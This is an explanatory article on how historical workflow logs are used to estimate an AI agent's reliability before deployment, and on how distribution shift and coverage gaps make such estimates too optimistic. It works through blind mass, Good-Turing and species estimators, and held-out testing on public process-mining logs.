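# Distribution shift between historical workflow logs and future agent behaviour: how coverage gaps affect estimated reliability

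## How a workflow log becomes a reliability estimate

A workflow log, or event log, is a time-ordered record of the steps that people and software took in many cases of the same kind of work, such as purchases, insurance claims or support tickets. Since the late 1990s, researchers in process mining have used these logs to find out how work in organisations is actually done. Before an organisation lets an AI agent (a program that chooses the next step and carries it out) handle live cases, it can now also use the logs to estimate how reliable the agent will be, by comparing the agent's choices with past work.

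The estimate applies to the agent's future work only if that work resembles the work in the log. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the log and the process that the agent meets or creates. It makes the estimate least reliable where the log has few or no examples, because the estimate already has little evidence behind it there.

### What the log holds

Each line of a log records one event. According to van der Aalst's *Process Mining*, an event usually has a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp, and often extras such as the person or system responsible, the cost or the location. A case is one complete run of the workflow, so all the events with the same identifier, in time order, give the history of one purchase or one claim.

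A much-studied public example is the purchasing log from ICPM's *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a data-analysis contest at the International Conference on Process Mining. The log comes from a multinational maker of coatings and paints. Each case is one line item on a purchase order, but a single item can involve many receipts and invoices. A year's rent, for example, has twelve of each. The log contains 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, covering 42 activities performed by 607 human users and 20 automated ones. Some events have no recorded user. The log also leaves out the workflow for approving orders and invoices, so despite its size it would give very little help to a company that wanted an agent to take over approvals.

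Someone also has to build the log, since company databases rarely store events in this form. Fahland (2022), in *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, calls extraction an act of modelling because the analyst decides which features of the raw data describe the behaviour. Those decisions affect the counts. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) points out that forcing every event into exactly one case can replicate events. One invoice that settles three line items may then appear three times, so one human decision would be counted as three pieces of evidence.

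### From counts to a figure for one step

To estimate reliability from logged events, the analyst must describe the case at each decision point. This description is called the state, and the analyst chooses how detailed to make it. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), which presents a framework for auditing agents before deployment, defines the state in several ways for the purchasing log. The coarsest definition uses only the current activity and gives 42 states. The finest adds the item type, whether the invoice must match a goods receipt, a range for the amount of money, and whether a human or a system acted, and gives 668 states. The action is the next activity in the log. A state and the action that follows it form a state-action pair.

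A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a person or agent uses to choose the next step in each state. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use the standard terms "logging policy" for the one that produced the data and "target policy" for the one being evaluated. Here the logging policy is how the clerks, and any software they worked with, chose each step, and the target policy is the agent's.

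The logging policy comes out of the log by counting. If N(s) is the number of times state s occurs, and N(s, a) the number of times step a followed it, then

estimated probability of step a in state s = N(s, a) / N(s).

In a hypothetical invoice workflow, the state "goods received, invoice matches, small amount" occurs 400 times. Clerks paid the invoice 380 times, blocked the payment 12 times and changed the price 8 times, so the estimated probabilities are 95%, 3% and 2%. An agent that always takes the most common step would match the log 95% of the time in this state. Averaging these figures over all states, weighted by how often each state occurs, gives a reliability figure for a single step. If the agent chooses steps in some other way, the analyst presents each logged state to it and scores the step it proposes.

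Such simple counting predicts surprisingly well. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, Weytjens and Weber (2026) tested a rule that uses only the current activity and predicts its most frequent successor. On most of their seven real logs, this rule matched or approached language models with billions of parameters.

Pal and Bhattacharya count a step as correct when it matches the next step in the record, because nobody can observe what would have followed a different one. Their reliability estimate therefore measures agreement with past behaviour. An agent that repeats a clerk's mistake is scored as correct, while one that chooses an equally good alternative to the recorded step is scored as wrong.

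The way the analyst describes the state can also distort the estimate. Weytjens and Weber report how often each partial history (everything that has happened in a case so far) occurs. In their version of the purchasing log, the ten most common histories make up 59% of the total. In another log, BPI 2015, the 201,243 histories include 168,344 different ones, so at least four in five of the different histories occur exactly once. If the analyst used the whole history as the state, the most common step in each of those states would have an estimated accuracy of 100%, based on one example.

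### Covered and blind decisions

The support of a policy is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives a probability above zero. Estimation from logs requires at least that the logging policy's support include the target policy's. Jiang and Xie state this condition, which means that the people in the log must have had some chance of taking any step the agent might take in the same situation. If no clerk ever split an invoice in two, the log has no data on what happens when an agent does.

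Coverage is the stricter requirement that the log contain enough examples of the states the agent will face and the actions it will take. Che (2025) writes in *A Tutorial* that the data must include the key state-action pairs with sufficiently high probability. In practice, an analyst picks a threshold. With a minimum of 50 examples per pair, the invented workflow covers "small matching invoice, pay", which has 380 examples, but not "small matching invoice, block payment", which has 12. Counting only states would hide this gap because small matching invoices are common in the log.

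How much a pair with few logged examples matters depends on how often the agent encounters it. Occupancy is the share of all decisions that fall in a given state or pair under a given policy; *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) describes it as, roughly, a normalised count of visits. It depends on both the policy and the work. If an agent blocked 30% of those small invoices, 120 of its 400 decisions about them would fall in a pair with 12 logged examples. It would also create more blocked invoices, and so have to make more decisions about unblocking them.

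Add up the occupancy of every pair below the threshold and the result is the blind mass, B. Every decision is either covered or blind, so the law of total probability gives

reliability = (1 − B) × accuracy on covered decisions + B × accuracy on blind decisions.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, prove this decomposition for the states that any predictor encounters, and Pal and Bhattacharya use it for state-action pairs. Because it is an identity, it requires no assumptions about the agent, and the only difficulty is estimating its terms.

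Suppose the invoice workflow's log has 10,000 decisions, with 9,400 in covered pairs (those that occur at least 50 times) and 600 in blind pairs (those that occur less often). The agent is right on 96% of covered decisions and 60% of blind ones. B is 6% in the log, so the estimated reliability is 0.94 × 96% + 0.06 × 60% = 93.8%. If the agent makes 20% of its decisions in blind pairs once it is at work, its actual reliability is 0.80 × 96% + 0.20 × 60% = 88.8%.

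| Per 10,000 decisions | Accuracy | Decisions, log's mix | Errors, log's mix | Decisions, agent's mix | Errors, agent's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pairs | 96% | 9,400 | 376 | 8,000 | 320 |
| Blind pairs | 60% | 600 | 240 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 616 | 10,000 | 1,120 |

The difference of five percentage points means nearly twice as many errors. Only where the agent makes its decisions has changed between the two totals, not its skill.

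This mistake is easy to make because an agent's occupancy can't be measured before it is deployed. Pal and Bhattacharya define the blind mass in terms of the deployed policy and then estimate it from the frequencies in the log. That is a reasonable starting point, and methods for estimating B can improve on it, but in the example it gives 6% when the correct value is 20%.

The covered accuracy is also more trustworthy than the blind accuracy. If the analyst scores the agent on all the logged decisions, and these are independent, 9,400 of them are enough to estimate the covered accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points (at 95% confidence), and the 600 rarer ones are enough to estimate the blind accuracy to within about 4 points. But the blind accuracy of 60% is an average over the rare pairs in the log, weighted by how often each occurred there, and the agent's blind decisions may fall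 in quite different pairs. The log provides almost no useful evidence about any single rare pair, and none about a pair that never occurs in it. Three right answers out of five, for example, are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

One can fit a model to the covered pairs and extrapolate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander discuss this in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), where off-policy evaluation means judging one policy from data that another produced. They call the assumption behind such extrapolation "strong and unverifiable"; the data needed to verify it are missing.

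### Where the gap comes from

Three different things open a gap between the log's figure and the agent's reliability.

A finite log leaves out rare situations. Pal and colleagues stress that blind mass can be large even without distribution shift, because the work has a long tail of rare but valid states and the sample is too small to contain enough of each.

The agent can also choose differently from the people in the log. It then takes steps they seldom or never took, which lead to states they seldom or never saw.

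Finally, suppliers, prices and rules change after the log ends, which is why the *Process Mining Manifesto* advises against treating process mining as a one-time activity. These changes can also make the estimate wrong for the cases the log covers, since 5,000 examples of a pair are no help if a new tax rule has made the old step wrong.

As long as the two accuracies themselves stay put, the size and direction of the error follow from the decomposition:

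overestimate = (agent's B − log's B) × (covered accuracy − blind accuracy).

In the invoice example, the error is 0.14 × 0.36, or about 5 percentage points. The estimate is too high when the agent makes more blind decisions than the log contains and also does worse on them. If either difference is zero, there is no error, and if only one is negative, the estimate is too low.

There are decent reasons to expect a reliability estimate based on a log to be too high. A few sequences of steps tend to account for most of the cases in a log. In a log of road traffic fines that *Tailoring Machine Learning for Process Mining* (2023) examines, four sequences account for more than 88% of the cases, while 100 sequences occur once each. Van der Aalst observes that the unusual cases often contain most of the performance and compliance problems. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for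 Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) treats imbalance between activities as a common obstacle to predicting the infrequent ones, and Weytjens and Weber warn that a model can score high accuracy by predicting the dominant activity while it fails on the rare ones. These last two works concern models trained on the log itself, which will naturally be weak where the log has few examples. A language-model agent also has knowledge from other sources, and may handle a foreign-currency invoice well even if the log contains only two.

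Pal and Bhattacharya compared estimated reliability with the actual outcome. They counted steps in the earlier 80% of the purchasing cases and built a simulated agent that takes the most common step. An escalation gate, a rule that hands some decisions to a human, removed states with too few examples, too much ambiguity or too much money at stake. With the gate at a middle setting, they estimated from the counts that 67.5% of the agent's own steps would match the record in the later 20% of cases. The actual figure was 63.7%. A change in the work itself is a more likely cause of the overestimate than rare states, because the gate had already removed every state with fewer than 50 examples. The corresponding estimate for completed cases, calculated separately, was too low.

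Errors are also not always concentrated where data are thin. An agent will get some rare states right with no examples because they have only one sensible next step, while some common states are hard. In the purchasing log, one state in which a human has just changed the approval of a high-value order occurs 1,379 times, far above a threshold of 50, yet the next step is about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely steps. An agent may also make fewer decisions with little data behind them than the people before it did. One that always paid the small matching invoices would never enter the two thin pairs that account for 20 of the 400 decisions there, though whether it should have blocked some of those payments cannot be determined from the counts.

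## Measuring how much of the work a log covers

Splitting reliability into covered and blind decisions requires a value for the blind mass, and the simplest way to get one is to count. For a threshold of t logged examples, with N(s) and N(s, a) again the counts of a state and a pair, and d(s) and d(s, a) their occupancies,

state blind mass at t = sum of d(s) over all states with N(s) < t

state-action blind mass at t = sum of d(s, a) over all pairs with N(s, a) < t.

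State blind mass is the share of decisions that arise in unfamiliar situations. State-action blind mass also includes decisions where the situation is familiar but the step taken has few precedents. It is always at least as large as state blind mass, because a state-action pair can't occur more often than its state. As before, "blind mass" on its own means the state-action version.

Pal and Bhattacharya estimate d(s, a) from the log as N(s, a)/n, where n is the number of logged decisions. With this plug-in estimate, the blind mass is the fraction of logged decisions that fall in thin pairs.

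The right threshold depends on how precisely the analyst wants to estimate the success rate for a single pair. At 95% confidence, the worst-case margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 independent examples, 7 points with 200, and 3 points with 1,000.

### The purchasing log under three descriptions

Pal and Bhattacharya applied the plain count to the whole purchasing log. Every event except the last in each case has a next step, so the log contains about 1.34 million decisions. They repeated the count for three descriptions of the state.

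| State description | States | Pairs | State blind mass, t = 200 | State blind mass, t = 1,000 | State-action blind mass, t = 200 | State-action blind mass, t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | 498 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Plus item type and invoice-matching flag | 190 | 1,217 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Plus amount range and human or system | 668 | 3,262 | 1.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.5% |

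Under the finest description, about 168,000 decisions, or one in eight, fall in pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples, the threshold for a company that wants an uncertainty of 3 points per pair. If the company can accept 14 points, the threshold drops to 50 and the log is almost complete, with a blind mass of only 1.65%, or about 22,000 decisions.

Pal and Bhattacharya also compute a version that weights each decision by the money involved and by whether the next step is one of 18 exceptions, such as a price change or a cancelled receipt. At a threshold of 1,000, this risk-weighted blind mass is 5.1%. It is lower than the unweighted 12.5% because no weight exceeds 1, so the difference doesn't show that the thin pairs are less risky than the rest. Testing that would require comparing their average weight (about 0.40) with the average over all decisions.

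### How detailed should a state be?

The rows of the table differ only in how they describe the same purchasing work, yet the blind mass at a threshold of 1,000 nearly quadruples across them.

There is a good case for the finer descriptions. According to ICPM, some items in this log need a goods receipt before anyone may clear the invoice, while others don't need one. If the state is just the current activity, both kinds share the state "invoice recorded", and the next step is to clear the invoice 66% of the time. That figure averages over items that a clerk can clear at once and items where doing so would break the company's rules. An agent could therefore look fairly reliable while paying for goods that never arrived.

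Even the most detailed of the three descriptions may miss part of this difference. It includes the flag for invoicing based on goods receipts, but not the flag for whether the item needs a goods receipt. The included flag has the same value for two-way matching, which needs no receipt, and for three-way matching where the invoice may come first, so the description separates them only when the item type differs.

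On the other hand, any detail added to the state leaves fewer examples per pair, whether or not the detail matters. Suppose an analyst of the invoice workflow added the last digit of the order number to the state. The pair "small matching invoice, pay", with its 380 examples, would split into ten pairs of about 38 each, all below the threshold of 50. That split alone would raise the blind mass by 3.8 percentage points, even though the log would still contain all the relevant evidence.

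Pal and Bhattacharya warn that splitting states along irrelevant lines might reduce or distort the blind mass. With plain counting and a fixed threshold, splitting can't reduce it, because each decision ends up in a pair with at most as many examples as before. A rise in blind mass therefore doesn't show that the finer description is better, since a useless one would have raised it too.

To decide whether a state should include a detail such as the supplier's country, check whether splitting the cases by that detail changes what clerks do or how often it goes wrong. If clerks pay 95% of small matching invoices whatever the supplier's country, and payments go wrong equally often, the state can leave the country out. This check is weakest in rare states, where the choice matters most, because there are too few examples to reveal a difference. Some of the decision therefore has to rest on the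 judgment of people who know the rules of the work.

Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) argue in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery (Extended Abstract)* that a log's representativeness should be judged for the analysis it will be used in. The purchasing log is ample evidence of which activities exist, but it may be poor evidence of whether an agent should change the price on a very large order.

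An agent makes the choice harder in two ways. The first concerns who acted, which the finest description records as human or system. The analyst can label the agent's steps "system", which groups them with the overnight batch programs in the log, or "human", which groups them with the work of clerks. If the agent gets its own category, every state that follows one of its steps will be absent from the log.

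The other difficulty is that a language-model agent may read emails, contracts and its own earlier notes before it chooses. Pal and Bhattacharya expect coverage to get worse when such material is added to the state. In the extreme, no two states are identical, so the log would not cover any decision. Analysts can then measure the distance between states instead of sorting them into categories. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) studies an estimate based on the share of sample points that lie further than a radius r from all the others. An email about a late delivery would count as familiar if the log contains a sufficiently similar one. The analyst still has to choose the radius and the measure of similarity, and the same dilemma remains, because a large radius groups together situations that need different steps and a small one leaves every situation on its own.

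### Estimating the steps that never occurred

Plain counting has a defect at the lowest threshold, t = 1, where it always estimates the blind mass as zero. At this threshold, the blind mass is the unseen mass, which is the share of future decisions in pairs that the log does not contain. The plain count is zero because no logged decision can fall in such a pair.

The standard remedy is Good-Turing estimation. Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. The estimate is

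unseen mass ≈ f1 / n,

where f1 is the number of pairs that occur exactly once.

We can see why this works by removing one decision from the log and treating it as the next to arrive, which is the starting point of *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024). The decision would have been new if its pair appears nowhere else in the log, and familiar otherwise. If we do this for every decision in turn, the share that would have been new is f1/n.

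Suppose 120 pairs occur exactly once in the invoice workflow's 10,000 logged decisions. The estimated unseen mass is 120/10,000 = 1.2%. If the clerks kept working as before, about one decision in 83 would be a step with no example in the log.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good-Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 10,000 independent decisions, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate is within 3.5 points of the true unseen mass at least 95% of the time, so an estimate of 1.2% gives an upper bound of 4.7% at that confidence level. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, by McAllester and Schapire, derives a high-probability interval for the unseen mass directly.

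These guarantees must also hold for workflows in which nearly every pair is rare. In the invoice workflow, 94% of decisions are in well-covered pairs, and chance moves a count of around 120 by about 11 either way, so an error of a few tenths of a percentage point is more realistic.

An estimate of the unseen mass can have a small absolute error but a large relative one. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of this mass is consistent in relative terms. A log can therefore show that unseen steps are uncommon, but perhaps not whether they make up one decision in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The difference matters if a single such step could cause a large loss.

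*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with a smaller bias than Good-Turing on every distribution tested. The gain is slight for a log of this size, because the bias of Good-Turing is on the order of 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points.

### When plain counting is good enough

Good-Turing also gives estimates for pairs that do occur in the log. If f_k is the number of pairs that occur exactly k times, the estimated share of future decisions in those pairs is (k + 1) × f_(k+1) / n. The blind mass at threshold t covers all pairs with 0 to t − 1 examples, so adding up these terms gives

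Good-Turing blind mass = (1 × f_1 + 2 × f_2 + ... + t × f_t) / n.

The plain count stops one term earlier:

plain blind mass = (1 × f_1 + 2 × f_2 + ... + (t − 1) × f_(t−1)) / n.

The difference is t × f_t / n, the share of logged decisions that belong to pairs with exactly t examples. Such a pair just meets the threshold, but removing one of its decisions to treat as new leaves only t − 1 examples, which is too few.

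At t = 1 the two methods differ by the entire unseen mass. At higher thresholds the difference is usually small, because few pairs have exactly t examples. In the invoice workflow, a single pair with exactly 50 examples would raise the blind mass from 6% to 6.5%, and without such a pair the methods agree. In the purchasing log, each pair with exactly 1,000 examples would add 0.07 points to a blind mass of 12.5%, so the choice of method matters far less there than the choice of state.

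The Good-Turing estimate of the purchasing log's unseen mass also can't exceed 0.24%. The finest description has 3,262 pairs, so at most 3,262 can occur exactly once, and the estimate is the number that do divided by 1.34 million. If the same people kept doing the same work, hardly any steps would be entirely new.

### A blind mass of 95%

Pal and colleagues report much worse coverage, with a blind mass of about 95% at a threshold of only 5. They find this both in data from wrist-worn movement sensors and in a public sample of hospital records, and infer that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

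Blind-spot mass is presented as a Good-Turing measure, but the reported results come from plain counting. This is a minor problem. The hospital sample has 275 admissions, and the state is the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. A blind-spot mass of 94.9% means that 261 admissions have a code with fewer than five examples. The other 14 can belong to at most two codes, and only one of those could have exactly five examples, so Good-Turing would add at most 1.8 percentage points. For the sensor data, with 1,674 short recordings, it could add at most about 5 points. If anything, plain counting makes the 95% too low.

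The sample size and the choice of states are much more serious problems. With only 275 admissions and so many possible diagnosis codes, few codes are likely to reach five examples. A larger sample from the same hospital would have a lower blind mass even if the mix of patients stayed the same.

For the sensor data, the 95% comes from a state description that divides each activity by fine ranges of tilt and movement intensity. If the state is the activity alone, the 1,674 recordings fall into 12 classes, with an average of about 140 each. Coarser ranges could have given a much lower figure, and finer ones a figure close to 100%. The matching 94.9% figures are therefore weak evidence that the two datasets have anything in common.

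A model doesn't necessarily fail in a blind state. For example, the walking class has 307 recordings, and a model that has learned from all of them may well recognise walking at a wrist angle that occurs only three times among them. Finding out whether it does requires measuring its accuracy on blind states as well as counting examples.

The paper's warning about long tails is sound, but its 95% figure can't be assumed to hold for a workflow log. The purchasing log has a blind mass of 1.65% at a threshold ten times as high, mostly because it has thousands of times as many decisions as the hospital sample has admissions.

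### Missing kinds of step and missing decisions

A log can lack many kinds of step and still contain nearly all the steps that matter for everyday work. Similarly, ecologists surveying a forest may have missed half the beetle species even though almost every beetle they meet belongs to a species they know. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* (2021) treats log completeness as a special case of this species problem and compares several methods from ecology on real and artificial logs.

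Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, use an estimator called Chao1. If a log contains S different species, of which f1 occur once and f2 twice, the estimated total number is

S + f1² / (2 × f2).

Completeness is S divided by this total. Coverage, in the ecologists' narrower sense, is one minus the unseen mass, or approximately 1 − f1/n.

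Suppose the invoice log contains 260 different pairs, 120 of them once and 40 twice. Chao1 gives 260 + 120²/80 = 440 pairs, so the log is 59% complete. This figure is optimistic because Chao1 is a lower bound on the true number. Coverage is still 98.8%, since the 180 or more missing pairs together account for only about 1.2% of decisions. An organisation needs the coverage figure to estimate how often the agent will meet something new, but should look at completeness when drawing up a list of situations to test.

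Completeness and coverage both depend on what counts as a species. Imenkamp and colleagues use the nine-event sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E as an example. If each activity is a species, there are five, of which two occur once and two occur twice. Chao1 estimates six activities in total, so completeness is 83%, and coverage is 82%. Species can also be the steps from one activity to the next, which are the state-action pairs in the coarsest description. The sequence has eight steps, seven of them distinct, and six of those occur once. The same formulas estimate 25 distinct steps and put both completeness and coverage at about 28%.

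Imenkamp and colleagues also list conditions under which the estimates fail. The formulas assume that every species would turn up again if the sample were large enough. Recording errors break this assumption because each one may look like a new kind of step. If 30 of the 120 pairs that occur only once in the invoice log were typing mistakes, the unseen mass due to genuine steps would be 0.9%. A step that the company has since abolished causes a similar problem. If a very small sample happens to contain no species that occurs only once, the estimates err in the opposite direction and show the sample as complete.

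Analysts can apply these methods without writing much code. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that calculates completeness and coverage for several definitions of a species. The program also estimates how many more cases an organisation would have to record to reach a target completeness, which helps in deciding whether to wait for more data or accept that some steps will remain rare.

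None of these estimators can identify the missing steps. *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2021) addresses the related problem of how well a process model will describe future cases. Resampling the logged cases only reproduces old ones, so the method also creates new cases by joining the beginning of one case to the end of another where the two share a short run of activities.

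Splicing produces plausible histories that nobody has recorded, but it can't produce a new step from one activity to the next, because the activity after the join comes from a case in which it already followed the same activity. It can therefore help to test an agent on unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, but it doesn't add any of the pairs that are unseen under the coarsest description.

### Decisions that come in runs

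Good-Turing assumes that logged decisions are independent draws, but they are not. In the purchasing log, 15.7% of all steps repeat the previous activity, and an entry on a service sheet is followed by another one 85% of the time. One case has 990 events. If an unusual step occurs four times in a row in a single case, it doesn't count towards f1, even though no other case contains it.

Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can become for a sequence that usually stays in its current state but, with a small probability p, jumps to a state drawn at random from a very large number of possibilities. After n steps, the sequence has visited only about n × p different states, so most of the possible states are still unseen. But few of the visited states occur exactly once, because the sequence usually stays in each for several steps. With p = 0.1, the true unseen mass can be at least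 75% while the Good-Turing estimate is 10% or less on average. A longer sequence doesn't reduce this error if the number of possible states grows in proportion.

Imenkamp and colleagues say that species estimates remain accurate when observations are dependent, as long as each species' share of the sample is close to its share of the whole population. The two papers agree, since the example doesn't meet this condition because most states never appear in the sample.

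Pananjady and colleagues' solution is an estimator called WingIt. To test whether a decision is new, WingIt ignores everything within a window around that decision and looks for the same item in the rest of the sequence. With a window of one decision, it reduces to Good-Turing. To estimate blind mass at threshold t, it counts the decisions whose item occurs fewer than t times outside the window.

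The window has to be long enough that where the sequence was at the start has little effect on where it is at the end. If that takes T steps, the mean squared error is of the order of T/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can do much better in the worst case. Roughly, if T is 10, then 10,000 decisions are as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. In practice T is unknown. The paper tests a way of choosing the window from the data, but its guarantee doesn't cover that method.

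In a workflow log, the natural window is the whole case, so the analyst can count a decision as new if its pair occurs in no other case. Suppose that, besides the 120 pairs that occur once, the invoice workflow has 90 decisions whose pairs recur only within a single case. The estimated unseen mass then rises from 1.2% to 2.1%.

For the purchasing log, even a whole case is too small a unit to leave out. According to ICPM, the log's line items belong to 76,349 purchase documents, or about 3.3 items per document. Items on the same order share a supplier and often a history, so an unusual step taken for one may well recur for the others. Leaving out whole documents would be safer, and where one supplier's orders follow an unusual routine, it might be better to leave out all of that supplier's orders.

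### Whose decisions the figures describe

All these estimates weight the pairs by how often they occur in the log. Good-Turing treats a decision that a clerk made as the new arrival. The 1.2% is therefore a forecast of how often the clerks would do something new if they kept doing the same work in the same way.

An agent's blind mass on the purchasing log depends on which steps it chooses. Suppose an agent always chooses the most common step and meets each state as often as the clerks did. Its blind mass can't be higher than the log's own, because if the most common step in a state has fewer than t examples, so do all the others. It also can't be lower than the state blind mass. Under the finest description, at a threshold of 1,000, it must therefore lie between 4.6% and 12.5%. An agent that always took a step without precedent in the log would have a blind mass of 100%.

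Good-Turing doesn't account for the second kind of agent, because it estimates only the probability of steps that the clerks would eventually have taken. If their software never let them split an invoice, a log ten times as long wouldn't contain a split invoice either, and the possibility would add nothing to f1.

An analyst who has access to the agent can do better by presenting each logged state to it and recording which step it would take:

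agent's blind mass at t ≈ sum over all states of N(s)/n × (probability that the agent picks a step with N(s, a) < t).

For the agent that blocks 30% of the small matching invoices and pays the rest, that state's contribution to the blind mass rises from the clerks' 0.2% to 1.2%. If the agent matches the clerks everywhere else, the total rises from 6% to 7%. The calculation still uses the clerks' state frequencies, so it leaves out all later decisions about the extra blocked invoices.

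## Why tests on held-out log cases can look too good

Analysts usually check a reliability estimate by holding back part of the log. They fit a model, or just count steps, on perhaps 80% of the cases and test on the rest. At each point in a held-out case, the model or agent gets the history so far and proposes a next step, which the analyst compares with the recorded step.

Testing on held-out cases is good at exposing estimates based on too few examples, such as an apparent accuracy of 100% from a single case. If the held-out cases are the most recent ones, the test also detects some of the changes in the work.

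However, the same people produced both parts of the log. A step that no clerk took, such as splitting an invoice, is missing from both, so the agent's score will be the same whether it would handle that step well or disastrously. The held-out part contains a few steps that the other part lacks, but only as often as clerks take new steps. In the invoice workflow, such steps made up 1.2% of decisions by the Good-Turing estimate, so an agent that got all of them wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points.

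### Most held-out histories are repeats

Researchers in process mining have long used held-out cases to compare models that predict the next activity. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) showed that this mostly tests models on sequences that also appear in the training data. They split each of five widely used logs six times, five times at random and once by starting date, with 80% of the cases for training. In every log, over 80% of the test prefixes (the sequences of activities up to each prediction) also occurred in the training cases, and in two logs nearly all did. This overlap is called example leakage.

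With so much overlap, a lookup table does well. Abb and colleagues built a baseline that finds the same prefix in the training cases and predicts the activity that most often came next. If the prefix is new, it uses only the last activity. In the two logs with almost complete overlap, the baseline was as accurate as a neural network that also had information such as who performed each step. In the others, it was a few percentage points less accurate.

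Leakage doesn't necessarily make the average score wrong. If 80% of the test's histories are repeats and 80% of next year's are too, the test has the right mix. But if the agent's own choices lead it into new histories more often and it does worse on those, the average will be too high, as it is with blind decisions.

The 80% also depends on what counts as a repeat. Abb and colleagues treat two prefixes as identical if they have the same activities in the same order. If they had included exact times and amounts, almost every prefix would have been unique. An agent that reads the supplier's emails may therefore face quite a new situation even when the prefix counts as a repeat.

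### Why a perfect model can score below 80%

Cases with identical histories often continue in different ways. If a model gives one answer per prefix, its accuracy is limited by how often the most common continuation occurs. Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process*, calculated this limit from the test cases themselves. For a help-desk log it is below 80%, even though nearly every test prefix is a repeat. A model that scores 78% on that log may have almost no room to improve.

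The limit is only approximate. A model that is also given the amount of money involved can exceed it by distinguishing cases with the same activities. But a prefix that occurs only once in the test cases automatically has a limit of 100%, so the calculated limit is too high for logs with many one-off histories.

Accuracy can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. In an example from Pfeiffer and colleagues, activities D and E can happen in either order. E comes next in 500 of 950 training examples, so the model always predicts E and is right 52.6% of the time. Later, E comes next in only 250 of 700 examples, so accuracy drops to 35.7%, even though the model is the same and both orders are still fine.

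Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend cross-entropy instead, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the recorded step. In the example, cross-entropy barely changes, from 0.309 to 0.315. It is a better measure of whether a model has learned how the process behaves. But an agent has to commit to one step, and cross-entropy doesn't measure whether that step was acceptable.

### Testing only on new histories

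In the same paper, Pfeiffer and colleagues used two logs, from 2012 and 2017, that record an earlier and a later version of one process. They trained two neural networks on the earlier half of each log's cases and tested them on the later half. Even with this split by date, 78–79% of the test prefixes were repeats. They then removed the repeats and tested again.

| Log | Information the model used | Accuracy, all test prefixes | Accuracy, new prefixes only |
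|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Activities | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| 2012 | Activities and context | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| 2017 | Activities | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| 2017 | Activities and context | 91.2% | 82.7% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points. Part of the drop may be because new prefixes tend to come from odder cases, which would be harder to predict anyway. But in the 2012 result, the two models were 1.4 points apart on the full test and 9 points apart on the new prefixes, which is a problem for anyone who uses the ordinary test to choose between models.

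Pfeiffer and colleagues also simulated logs to find out which kinds of novelty reduce accuracy most. Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order barely reduced it, as long as only one step could come next. Activities absent from the training data reduced it much more. In the harder version of that test, the accuracy of the model with context fell from 99.8% to 56.1%. When new activities, people and prices occurred together, it fell from 97.6% to 57.0%, while the model that used only activities stayed at 75%.

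They conclude that these models generalise well in almost all their scenarios, which is fair, since most of the scenarios rearrange familiar material. But an agent can easily create the exceptions. The first time it splits an invoice, the case gains an activity that was absent from the log used to fit the models.

Weytjens and Weber dealt with a different weakness: none of the next-activity papers they cite had tested its models against a baseline as simple as their counting rule. Their warning about rare activities holds for the purchasing log, where models had high accuracy but very low macro-F1, which weights rare and common activities equally.

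Weytjens and Weber also warn that a language model's training data may include the public logs. If it does, the model has already seen the held-out cases, however the log is split. This risk makes published scores on public logs harder to trust. A company's private log is much less likely to be in the training data.

### The test on the purchasing log

Pal and Bhattacharya's test on the purchasing log is a held-out test of this kind. They sorted the cases by completion time, used the first 201,387 for the estimate, and tested it on the last 50,347. They predicted an accuracy of 67.5% per step, and the simulated agent achieved 63.7%. With a stricter escalation gate, they predicted 72.1% and the agent achieved 68.4%. With a looser gate, they predicted 65.4% and it achieved 61.5%. Over the whole range of gates, the mean gap between prediction and result was 3.4 percentage points, and the largest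 was 4.0.

These gaps are small, but they are not evidence about a real language-model agent. The simulated agent copies the most common earlier step, so its predicted accuracy is how often the company's staff and software took that step in the earlier period, and its achieved accuracy is how often they took it in the later one. The gap therefore measures how much their behaviour changed, and it would be the same whichever language model the company planned to deploy.

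The simulated agent also never faces the consequences of its own decisions. When its step differs from the record, the test continues from the state that the recorded step led to. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their evaluation tests imitation and can't replace testing a deployed system.

The mean of 3.4 points is also less reliable than it seems, because all the gates use the same split and the same cases, so it summarises only one change between two periods. The gap could be 1 point or 10 at another company, or at the same company a few years later.

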